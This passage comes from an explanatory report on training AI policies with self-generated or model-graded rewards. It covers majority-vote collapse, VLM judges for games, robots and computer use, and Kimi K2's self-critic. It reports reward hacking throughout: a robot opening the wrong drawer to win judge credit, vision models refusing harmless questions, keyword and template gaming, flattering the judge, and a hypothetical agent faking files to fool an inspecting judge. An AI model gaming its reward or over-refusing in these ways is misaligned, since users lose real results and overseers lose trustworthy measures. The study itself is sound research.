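| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

Values just above 1 result from sampling error. On all five models, the votes pushed the policy in the same direction as the answer key, within the margin of error. This held even for Qwen3-4B, whose majority answer was right on only about a third of the problems in its first batch.

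A wrong vote has little effect on its own problem, because training adds up the changes from the whole batch and applies the total to one set of weights. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 problems with wrong votes from the first batch, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

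### Why scattered errors cancel

Each problem contributes a vector to the update. The vectors from correct rewards differ a lot, but they share a small component that helps on many problems. That component's total grows in proportion to the number of problems, B. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their total grows only in proportion to √B. Going from 100 problems to 10,000 multiplies the useful component by 100 and the total error by 10. If the errors also share a direction, both totals grow in proportion to B, so a larger batch does not shrink the error relative to the useful component.

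Wilson and colleagues call the sideways part of the voting update its misdirection, and measure its length relative to the update from the answer key:

misdirection² = ε × (s_e / s_g)² × [1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1) × ρ_g]

Here ε is the share of problems with a wrong vote, s_e is the typical length of one problem's error, and s_g is the typical length of its true update. The value ρ_e measures how closely the errors from different problems align, and ρ_g measures the same for the true updates. A value of 0 means that the directions are unrelated.

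Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, the errors are as long as the true updates, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value measured on Qwen3-4B. The formula then gives these values for misdirection:

| Problems in the batch | Scattered errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

On Qwen3-4B, the errors' measured alignment before training was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about what a random reward would produce.

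### Random flips and a shared rule

To test this explanation, Wilson and colleagues introduced errors into the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B's answers. In one version, they flipped rewards at random, and in another, they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The table shows the corrected agreement with the uncorrupted update.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
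|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With 30% random flips, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update is 40% as long but points the same way. The length rule favours short answers on every problem, so its errors add up. At a 30% error rate, its update points slightly away from the true one.

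Self-certainty also favours the same kind of answer on every problem. When answer length was controlled for, its corrected agreement was 0.97 on Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. This may help explain why self-certainty collapsed in every setting Rahman and colleagues tried, although it was one of the slowest rewards to fail in He et al.'s experiments.

Rahman and colleagues also tested wrong labels over whole training runs. They replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept the labels fixed. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models degraded at 50%. For some models, then, a high error rate does little harm if mistakes cannot feed back into later labels, as they can with a live majority vote.

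### Agreement on one update at a time

Wilson and colleagues measured updates over only about 20 training steps, but even in that time, training with the answer key produced a better policy than training with votes. They tested Qwen3-4B on 500 new problems, using the most common of 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with votes, and to 84.5% after training with the key. In a separate comparison after ten steps, doubling the number of problems per step did not clearly close the gap, so misdirection within single updates is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

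Small errors may accumulate over many steps. Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.03 between the voting errors from different steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true updates. The voting errors therefore tended only slightly toward a shared direction.

The main comparison also left out 92 of the 256 problems in Qwen3-4B's first batch. All 16 attempts at each of these problems had the same true reward, apparently because the policy never solved them. An answer key produces no update in such cases, but a vote often does. When Wilson and colleagues included these problems, the corrected agreement hardly changed, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

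### How a shared error can take over

He et al.'s sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it does not explain why a policy would end up giving the same answer to all of them. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which problems influence one another. Each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the policy's leaning towards plus on problem i is:

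zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The number uᵢ affects only that problem. The number v affects all of them, like a general habit of answering plus, and λ sets the strength of its effect. If the policy answers plus with probability p, a majority vote over three attempts changes its leaning on average in proportion to:

push = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

Suppose p is 0.6 on half of the problems and 0.4 on the rest. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in v. Now suppose chance raises p to 0.65 and 0.45. The pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. Their sum is positive, so v grows and moves every problem further towards plus.

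A confident policy corrects the same kind of disturbance. If p is 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.1 on the rest, a small shift to 0.92 and 0.12 produces pushes of +0.062 and −0.080. The negative push is larger, so v moves back. Disturbances grow when the policy gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time, and are corrected when it does so more often.

Voting also makes the policy more confident on each problem, which eventually stops the growth of v. But with N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives a contribution from every problem. A larger training set therefore leaves more time for a shared habit to grow. Ding calculates that collapse begins at roughly this number of problems:

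critical N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

The initial imbalance is δ. G is larger when the policy starts less confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. Simulations of the model confirmed this pattern.

Ding then trained a small Transformer (the type of network that language models use) to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. One version was designed to cancel any general preference for one answer, and it never collapsed to a single answer. When Ding added such a preference back, some runs collapsed again, and nearly all did when the preference was strong enough.

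The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Predictions from the untrained networks were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should almost never have collapsed did so in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory does not yet explain quantitatively why He et al. saw a threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

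*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) provides some evidence from a language model. Under majority voting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer 1 to almost every problem, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. This habit is the kind of shared preference that Ding describes. In another version, the reward directly changed the probability of only the text before the final answer, not the tokens in the answer itself. This blocked the most direct way to reinforce the habit and prevented the collapse, keeping accuracy close to that of training with true rewards.

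### Whether the two accounts fit together

The two accounts are compatible because Wilson and colleagues measured how far errors misdirect an update at a given moment, while Ding describes how a tiny shared error can grow over many updates. Early in training, the policy makes different mistakes on different problems that mostly cancel out. If one answer then becomes slightly too common across problems, the votes reinforce it until the mistakes are nearly all the same.

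The timing is consistent with this account. Wilson and colleagues' run made only 52 updates, whereas the policy that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600. Wilson and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate when a policy trains on the same problems again, but repetition probably did not cause the decline in the DAPO run, because at 16 problems per step the policy had seen only about 6,400 to 9,600 of the 17,398 problems when it peaked.

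The link is still an inference, because none of these experiments tracked the alignment of errors from the first step to the collapse. The slight alignment between steps could have been the start of a shared habit or stayed harmless. A collapse to one answer also doesn't explain why training with the answer key was already ahead after 20 steps, when errors within each batch were still scattered.

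The accounts also have different implications for batch size. A larger batch cancels scattered errors, but in Ding's model it raises the critical number of problems only slightly. A designer could therefore measure almost perfect agreement with the answer key in a large early batch and still see the policy collapse later.

### Stopping early and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the decline. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and used accuracy on them to choose when to stop. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on all the test sets, so this small sample was enough to preserve most of the gain.

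In another experiment, training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the decline enough for the policy to keep improving over three passes. It came to perform about as well as a policy trained on all of DAPO with the answer key. Designers can select these problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the starting model's answers agree most often.

Another option is to take the votes from the starting model and keep them fixed. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this stabilised training and performed about as well as live votes. Wilson and colleagues found that, at step 20, fixed votes were right on 33% of problems and live votes on 35%, but fixed votes delivered only 63% of the useful part of the true update, compared with 98% for live votes. Fixed votes may therefore slow learning while preventing a shared mistake from reinforcing itself.

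Designers without an answer key could check whether one final answer is becoming common across unrelated problems. This check would have revealed the collapses to 0 and 1, but varied answers don't rule out failure. When Ding added a reward for using both answers equally often, the Transformer stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on a different rule unrelated to the task.

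### What a VLM agent would need

An agent choosing actions is probably more likely to repeat the same error than a model answering mathematics problems. Different problems usually have different answers, so the same wrong answer rarely recurs, but an agent in a game chooses from the same few actions on every screen. If the reward comes from a vote among the policy's sampled actions, and the wrong votes are often for "move forward", those errors push the weights in a similar direction each time. Misreading images can have the same effect, since an agent that mistakes orange light for fire may do so at every camp.

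A VLM agent's errors would cancel only if its batches covered many unrelated scenes and tasks, and its mistakes depended on the particular scene. A batch of 256 screens from a few attempts in one valley would not be enough, because neighbouring screens look alike and tend to produce the same mistake. The agent would also need to succeed fairly often, because on tasks it always fails, there are no successes to outweigh the wrong votes.

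*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* mentions uses of self-certainty in online shopping and image reasoning. Better results in such systems would not show whether their errors were scattered or aligned, since a policy can improve for hundreds of steps before it collapses. Wilson and colleagues measured how aligned the errors were only on text, and no other experiment in this section measured this on images or actions.

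Researchers could make this measurement without a full training run. In a game whose internal state records success, they could collect several attempts at each of a few hundred tasks. They could then calculate the updates from votes and from true outcomes, and compare them across two halves of the tasks. As a simpler first check, they could count how often each action won the wrong votes. If "move forward" won half of them, the errors would probably not cancel.

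## Training experiments with images, video and screens

An agent that earns extra reward from a VLM can do worse than one without it. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this result in three games with sparse rewards: the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a navigation task in the grid world Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. An expert wrote step-by-step instructions for each game. The VLM was CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, or a similar model for video. It turned the agent's behaviour and the current instruction into vectors, and the agent earned more reward the closer the two vectors were in direction.

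| Score (higher is better) | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With a novelty reward | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With a VLM reward for the current image | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With a VLM reward for changes between images | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| The same, repaired, with a novelty reward | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

### Why similarity misled the agents

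To find the cause, Huang and colleagues altered attempts or their instructions so that the two no longer matched. They played some attempts backwards and added "do not" to the instructions for others. They also joined two tasks together, then swapped their order or cut one off. The VLM still gave these mismatched pairs high scores. A similarity score depends on the things an instruction mentions, so it barely distinguishes "take the red pill" from "take the blue pill". During training in *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs.

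Huang and colleagues then compared missed rewards with false ones. Starting from a reward that recognized every subgoal, they removed a percentage of the rewarded states in one version and added a small false reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of map locations in the other. The false rewards lowered the final score more. The comparison is uneven, because a map has many more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage produces more false positives than misses. But false rewards should also do more harm in general, because an agent that misses a reward keeps exploring, while a false reward draws it somewhere it must later leave to complete the step it skipped.

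Their remedy pays once for each instruction, and pays less if the VLM accepts that instruction too readily:

reward = max(verdict − frequency, 0)

The verdict is 1 if the similarity passes a strict threshold and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set the threshold using known successes. The frequency is the share of time steps in the previous round at which the VLM classified the instruction as fulfilled. If the frequency for "climb the ladder" was 30%, climbing the ladder now earns a reward of 0.7.

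Combined with the novelty reward, the repaired VLM reward clearly beat novelty alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* and roughly matched it in Minigrid. In Crafter, the agent still scored lower than one with only the task reward, and subtracting the frequency worsened its results, possibly because a survival game requires some actions often and the formula treats frequent success as a sign of error.

### Robots trained on written verdicts

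Newer VLM judges take several images and an instruction and produce a written verdict, rather than comparing two vectors, so designers can specify which object counts or what a finished task looks like. *Large Reward Models* (2026) adapted a VLM to estimate progress, detect completion and compare moments in an attempt. Using its progress scores to weight the examples a robot imitated gave better results than ordinary imitation in all four real-world tasks tested.

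Written verdicts can still contain the most harmful kind of error, a false report of success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a nut on a peg, using verdicts from an off-the-shelf VLM as the only reward. The VLM often reported success when the robot had only picked up the nut. Across five runs, the reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

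Gumbsch and colleagues left the VLM unchanged and reworded its instruction. They took three successful demonstrations of each task and cut them off at every possible point, which gave them many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second VLM looked at the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposed a new instruction, which replaced the old one if it scored higher on:

objective = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

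The small weight makes false positives far more harmful than missed successes. On a task where the robot moves a can, 100 rounds of rewording the instructions cut the false-positive rate from 26.1% to 0 but raised the miss rate from 0 to 31.2%. The best instructions described how objects look and listed visible conditions for success. Some were odd but effective, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM identified it as red.

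Robots trained with the reworded instructions did better than those trained with the originals. On one simulated task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, they came close to robots trained on the true outcome. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, training with the reworded instructions worked as well as training with a hand-written success check, averaged over three runs. In the simulated comparison, robots achieved almost nothing when the reward was similarity to a demonstration or the score from *RoboReward*'s fine-tuned judge.

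The false-positive rate of zero applies only to the demonstrations used for the rewording. The failed clips in that set were all early parts of successful attempts, so they could not be used to test whether the judge would accept a robot that did the wrong thing.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on wrong-object failures. The robot had to open the middle of several drawers, and opening the upper one instead counted as a wrong-object failure. The main judge, Robometer, is a frozen model that scores eight images from an attempt. It is separate from the policy, which generates arm movements and is not a VLM, so this is not self-rewarding training. Other runs used the simulator's record of the true outcome as the reward, a control that most robot studies would need.

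| Share of attempts (%) | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the true outcome | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Trained on corrected Robometer scores | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training on Robometer's scores raised both the success rate and the wrong-drawer rate, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. The RoboReward judge had the same effect. Luo and colleagues got the results in the real-robot columns by running the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 trials per row.

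A standard test of the judge would not have revealed the problem either. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that made little progress, which are easy to recognize. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Its scores reflected whether a drawer had opened, but not reliably whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

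#### Predicting what training will amplify

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy under a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of e^(score / β)

He and colleagues' sharpening theorem starts from the same formula. Here, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, the formula would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, and lower other failures from 69% to 47%. Those are close to the measured changes.

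A failure can therefore become more common even if the judge scores it below a real success, as long as it scores above the attempts it replaces. When most early attempts are hopeless, almost any failure that looks like progress scores higher than they do. For example, a campfire agent that usually wanders about might learn to stack logs without lighting them at the same time as it learns to light fires, even if the judge scores lit fires slightly higher.

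In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube beside a decoy, and stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the red cube. The robot's starting policy chose a cube by position. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would become more common in one arrangement, where Robometer gave them an average of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The share of decoy stacks there rose from 20% to 69%. In the two arrangements where they had predicted no increase, it fell from 18% to zero.

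Designers can therefore test a judge with relatively few attempts. They collect attempts by the untrained policy, label the outcomes and compare the judge's average scores for each outcome. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. The test was correct in all nine of their main comparisons, seven of which they predicted in advance. Like the exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues, it covers only the failures that designers have thought to label.

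To remove the false credit, their program puts every object that the instruction does not mention back in its starting position after each simulated attempt, renders the images again and shows them to the same judge. This returns the upper drawer to its partly open starting position. Before training, the correction lowered the average score of wrong-drawer attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. Policies trained with it performed about as well as those trained on the true outcome. The correction needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can move objects back, so it can't be used for practice on a physical robot.

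### Refusals, keywords and templates

Policies that only answer questions about images have fewer ways to mislead a judge than robots do, but they can still learn behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Most of the rewards came from fixed rules, not from a judge. The simplest rule checked only whether the policy had refused. The second also counted how many words the answer shared with a reference answer, and the third added credit for mentioning objects in the image and a penalty for unsupported words.

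A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then checked the trained policies' answers for reward hacking. It had the reference answer and the question's risk label, but it was also a VLM, so the rates below may include its mistakes.

| Answers labelled as hacking (%) | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Refusal and shared words | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
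| Refusal, shared words and image objects | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Yao and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking. In decision hacking, the policy refuses harmless questions. In evidence hacking, it names objects in the image without using them to answer. In reward-form hacking, it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the image shows.

The simplest rule makes refusal attractive whenever the policy is unsure. On a dangerous question, refusing earns 3 and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. If p is the policy's estimate that the question is dangerous, the expected rewards are:

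refuse: 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

answer: 1.5(1 − p) − 3p = 1.5 − 4.5p

Refusing has the higher expected reward once the probability that a question is harmful exceeds one third, so a policy that follows this reward will refuse many questions it considers probably harmless. For questions labelled ambiguous, the reward is 2 for refusing and 0.5 for answering. Adding ambiguous questions to training and testing raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1%.

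#### Measuring the damage

Yao and colleagues also calculated the hacking rate among only those answers that earned a higher reward than the model's answer before reinforcement learning, because the overall rate doesn't show whether the reward encourages hacking. With the first two rules, this second rate was higher than the overall rate at both 2B and 32B, which means the gains in reward were concentrated on bad answers. The measure doesn't account for whether the earlier answer already involved hacking, so on its own it can't prove that training created the failure.

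The large VLM scored the earlier and new answers from 0 to 10. With the refusal-only rule, the 32B model's new answer was worse than its earlier one in 54.9% of cases. With the reference words added, the average score rose slightly, but 26.4% of the new answers were still worse. A larger model and a better reward each reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

Hacking rates also varied with the training method in a separate stress test, where the reward was 5 for one exact refusal sentence and much lower for anything else. The rates were 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, they fell from 67.2% in the 2B model to 45.5% in the 8B model. A reward this crude exaggerates the problem, but the results suggest that a method that learns quickly from a good reward may also learn quickly from a bad one.

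Rewarding models for naming objects in the image backfired at every model size. The rule matched words against a list, so naming an object earned credit whether or not the answer depended on it. In a test with charts, Yao and colleagues instead had a VLM judge whether the answer was grounded in the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps if the check is reliable. The result is weak support for that conclusion, because the task changed along with the check and the same VLM apparently both supplied the reward and measured hacking.

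### When a correct answer ignores the video

A policy can learn to answer correctly without using everything it was shown, even when an answer key supplies the reward. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to answer questions about videos. Xu measured how much the answers depended on the order of events by shuffling the frames of each test video and counting how often the answer stayed the same. The test used 640 five-choice questions about the order or progress of events.

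Early in training, 75–78% of answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. Between about steps 16 and 24 that share jumped to around 91%, and a second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Xu calls this a visual shortcut, but shuffling leaves every frame intact, so the policy may still have used the details of each image while relying less on their order.

Xu then added a penalty of strength λ for answers that were correct but did not change when the frames were shuffled:

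reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × right format − λ × (correct and unchanged)

| Penalty strength λ | Unchanged answers late in training | Accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | the shortcut formed and stayed |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | it formed, peaking at 89%, then reversed |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | the penalty suppressed it early |

Xu also tested the penalty's timing by taking the policy trained without one and training it for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the jump, but ended between 78% and 88% when it started after the shortcut was established. The shortcut was therefore reversible, but adding the penalty earlier worked better, at least in this one model.

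It is less clear whether the penalized policies understood the videos better. Xu suggests that the lost accuracy came from answers the policy had reached without watching properly, but the reward formula could also explain the loss. At λ = 1, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so the policy earns more by answering incorrectly when a few frames are enough to answer the question. The penalty and the measurement also use the same kind of shuffle, so the policy could improve its score by reacting to disorder in the frames without learning to follow events. A test with a different change to the video, such as cutting out the decisive moment, would help separate these explanations.

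### Answering from a description alone

Another way to make a policy use an image is to check whether it can describe the relevant details. *Vision-SR1*, by Li and colleagues, has the model answer each question twice, first from the image and then from its own description. The description is rewarded only if the second answer matches the answer key.

A correct first answer earns its own reward. Training compares the two kinds of reward separately and weights them equally, so a good description can be rewarded even when the first answer is wrong.

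This reward checks whether the description contains enough information to reach the right answer, not whether it is true, so a description can earn the reward despite invented details that don't affect the answer. The model has also seen the question, so it can solve the problem while describing the image and include the answer in the description for the second step to copy. If general knowledge is enough to answer the question, even an empty description could earn full reward.

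The method relies on an answer key more than the term "self-rewarding" suggests. Li and colleagues trained on about 47,000 questions with known answers. Suppose an agent looks at an unlit campfire, describes it as burning and answers that the fire is lit. A second answer based on that description will agree with the first, and only the answer key shows that both are wrong. If the method rewarded agreement between the two answers instead, it would reward consistent misreadings of the image.

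The fairest baseline is the same models trained on the same questions using only the reward for the first answer. Compared with that baseline, adding the visual reward raised average accuracy across seven tests from 47.1% to 48.8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, from 50.7% to 52.2% in a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 46.0% to 49.5% in a 7-billion-parameter model from a different family.

Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly after an inadequate description. To test the descriptions, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash try to answer from them. Adding the visual reward lowered the simple average of this rate over the seven tests from 9.1% to 8.4% in the 3-billion-parameter model, but it stayed at 8.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The visual reward improved accuracy a little, but there is little evidence that it did so by reducing shortcuts.

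### Correcting a judge's known error rates

Computer-use agents often have no answer key, but designers can label a sample of attempts and estimate how often a judge is wrong. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, use these estimates to correct the reward:

corrected reward = (verdict − false-positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

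The verdict is 1 or 0. If the judge accepts 20% of failures and misses 10% of successes, the denominator is 0.7. An accepted attempt then earns 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14, and a rejected one earns −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29. On average, the errors cancel:

real success: 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1

real failure: 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0

Sumyk and Kosovan trained UI-TARS with PPO, using verdicts that a 7-billion-parameter VLM made from the final screenshot. They estimated the VLM's error rates separately for each operating system, on held-out tasks. The table shows success rates for agents each trained on a single operating system.

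| Success rate (%) | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Trained on raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Trained on corrected verdicts | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

The corrected reward did better on all three, but the reason is uncertain. The formula subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides the result by another, so it changes the size of the rewards without changing which attempts earn more. In versions of GRPO that subtract the group's average and divide by its spread, the correction would cancel out. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that methods like PPO should also be unaffected on average, though the size of the rewards can matter in practice. They report no repeated runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

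The correction also assumes that the judge accepts every kind of failure equally often. Suppose the campfire judge accepts 20% of failures overall but 60% of those that show a sunset. These sunset failures would still earn an average corrected reward of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.57, so training would still reward the policy for seeking sunsets. As sunsets became more common, the overall false-positive rate would rise above the original 20% estimate. Designers could estimate error rates for each kind of failure, but they would then have to identify the kind of failure before correcting each reward.

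### Judges that inspect the computer

Better information can remove errors that rescaling cannot. A screenshot may show that an agent clicked "save", but not what the saved file contains. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VAGEN, a judge that can gather more evidence. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough, it opens earlier screenshots, and if those aren't enough either, it runs commands or uses the mouse and keyboard to inspect the computer. For instance, it can open a shop's order page to check whether an agent bought a book.

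Checking an outcome is often easier than producing it. According to OSWorld's rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the benchmark's tasks as an agent and judged 83.1% of its own attempts correctly. Because the rules were wrong about some successful attempts, Cui and colleagues also had people label the attempts, and the model's measured accuracy as a judge rose to 92.9%.

VAGEN also did well at judging attempts by a weaker agent, UI-TARS. Its precision was 88.5%, compared with 76.6% for a screenshot-only judge like the one in ZeroGUI, an earlier system. Both judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the underlying model does not explain the difference. The published figures imply that VAGEN accepted about 5% of failed attempts and the screenshot judge about 10%. When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's ability to interact with the computer, its accuracy on these attempts, measured by the benchmark's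 rules, fell from 85.0% to 79.2%.

They then trained UI-TARS with GRPO on about 6,000 generated tasks, using different judges to supply the reward. Success on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the judge, and to 30.5% with the next best judge, which also inspects the computer but makes less use of the screenshots. Success improved with every judge tested. The results were scored with OSWorld's own rules, so the gain does not come from lenient grading.

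Inspection has drawbacks. VAGEN took about 15 steps to judge each UI-TARS attempt, and it needs the computer to stay as the agent left it. It can also alter the evidence by changing a file or a setting. A policy trained on its judgments for long enough might learn which places VAGEN inspects and make only those look right, for example by creating a file with the correct name but the wrong contents. Cui and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

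### Voting on a verdict

Designers can also ask a judge for several verdicts on the same attempt. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of failures and 90% of successes each time, and its errors are independent. The table shows the results for three verdicts.

| Rule | Failures accepted | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 30% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| All three must accept | 2.7% | 72.9% |

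Requiring a unanimous vote makes sense when false positives in the reward do the most harm, although it also rejects more real successes. But repeated verdicts from one VLM are rarely independent. If the VLM consistently mistakes a sunset for a fire, it will accept the attempt in all three votes. The limits on panels of different judges apply even more strongly to repeated votes from one VLM.

Cui and colleagues tested taking a majority vote over repeated judgements. To keep one check from affecting the next, they let the judge read files and settings but not change them. Voting improved VAGEN more than it improved the comparison judges. They suggest this is because VAGEN can inspect the computer differently each time. One check might look only at the screen, while another opens the file and finds the mistake. Judging the same final screenshot three times doesn't help if the evidence was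 never on the screen.

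## What developers report from large training runs

Most of the controlled text experiments used policies with at most 14 billion parameters. Companies also use model-graded rewards to train much larger models, and two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, have described how they did so for text.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot's language model Kimi K2 has just over a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training it with verifiable rewards on mathematics, logic and programming. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no answer key, so on those tasks K2 ranked its own responses.

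Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on preference data to teach it to judge responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy (the "actor") wrote several responses to a prompt, and the judge (the "critic") compared them in pairs. Moonshot then compared each response's reward with the group's average, as in GRPO.

The critic used written rubrics. The core criteria were clear, relevant answers, natural conversation and an objective tone without flattery. Moonshot's staff wrote other rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics could be mandatory, but the critic could weigh the rest against its own preferences, so the written criteria did not fully determine the reward.

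Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, barred a response from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why it was a good response. Such sentences might sway a judge without improving the answer, much like the judge-style comments that Kenton and colleagues' policy inserted into its solutions. The appendix listing these rules gives no figures for how often K2 broke them.

### Keeping the critic up to date

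Moonshot kept training the critic as the actor improved, using the actor's latest attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. For example, if the actor gets an equation wrong, the answer key shows the mistake and the critic can learn from it. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgment on tasks without an answer key too.

These tasks give the critic an external check, but only in fields where a program can verify the answer. A critic that gets better at spotting wrong equations may not get better at recognizing a good short story, and Moonshot's description of the method doesn't report measuring whether the skill transfers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and judges that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. In creative writing, only the preference data and the human-written rubrics would counteract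 this.

Moonshot writes in its announcement on the Kimi website that the model "acts as its own critic". It is unclear from the technical description whether the actor and the critic share one set of weights or are separate copies, so the critic's rankings may or may not feed back into its own weights.

### A bias towards confident answers

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour responses that sound confident. The rubrics penalize disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single, decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation. K2 may therefore overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions.

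This kind of drift can happen even when the critic makes no mistake. Suppose smoke hides the logs in the campfire game, and one agent reports that the fire may be lit while another says it is burning. Under these rubrics, the second report could score higher even though both agents saw the same image. Rules against self-assessment make it harder for agents to flatter the judge, but they can also discourage agents from reporting real uncertainty.

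### How K2 performed

The best evidence on K2's open-ended answers comes from LMSYS Arena, a website where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On 17 July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models. The voters were people, not the critic, but people may also prefer confident answers, so the high rank doesn't show that K2 avoided overstating its certainty.

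On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the answers, K2 had a win rate of 85.0% in creative writing. The next best model in Moonshot's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 72.8%. K2's critic had supplied the reward for creative writing, so self-critique may have made K2 a better writer, but it may also have trained K2 to produce text that language models rate highly.

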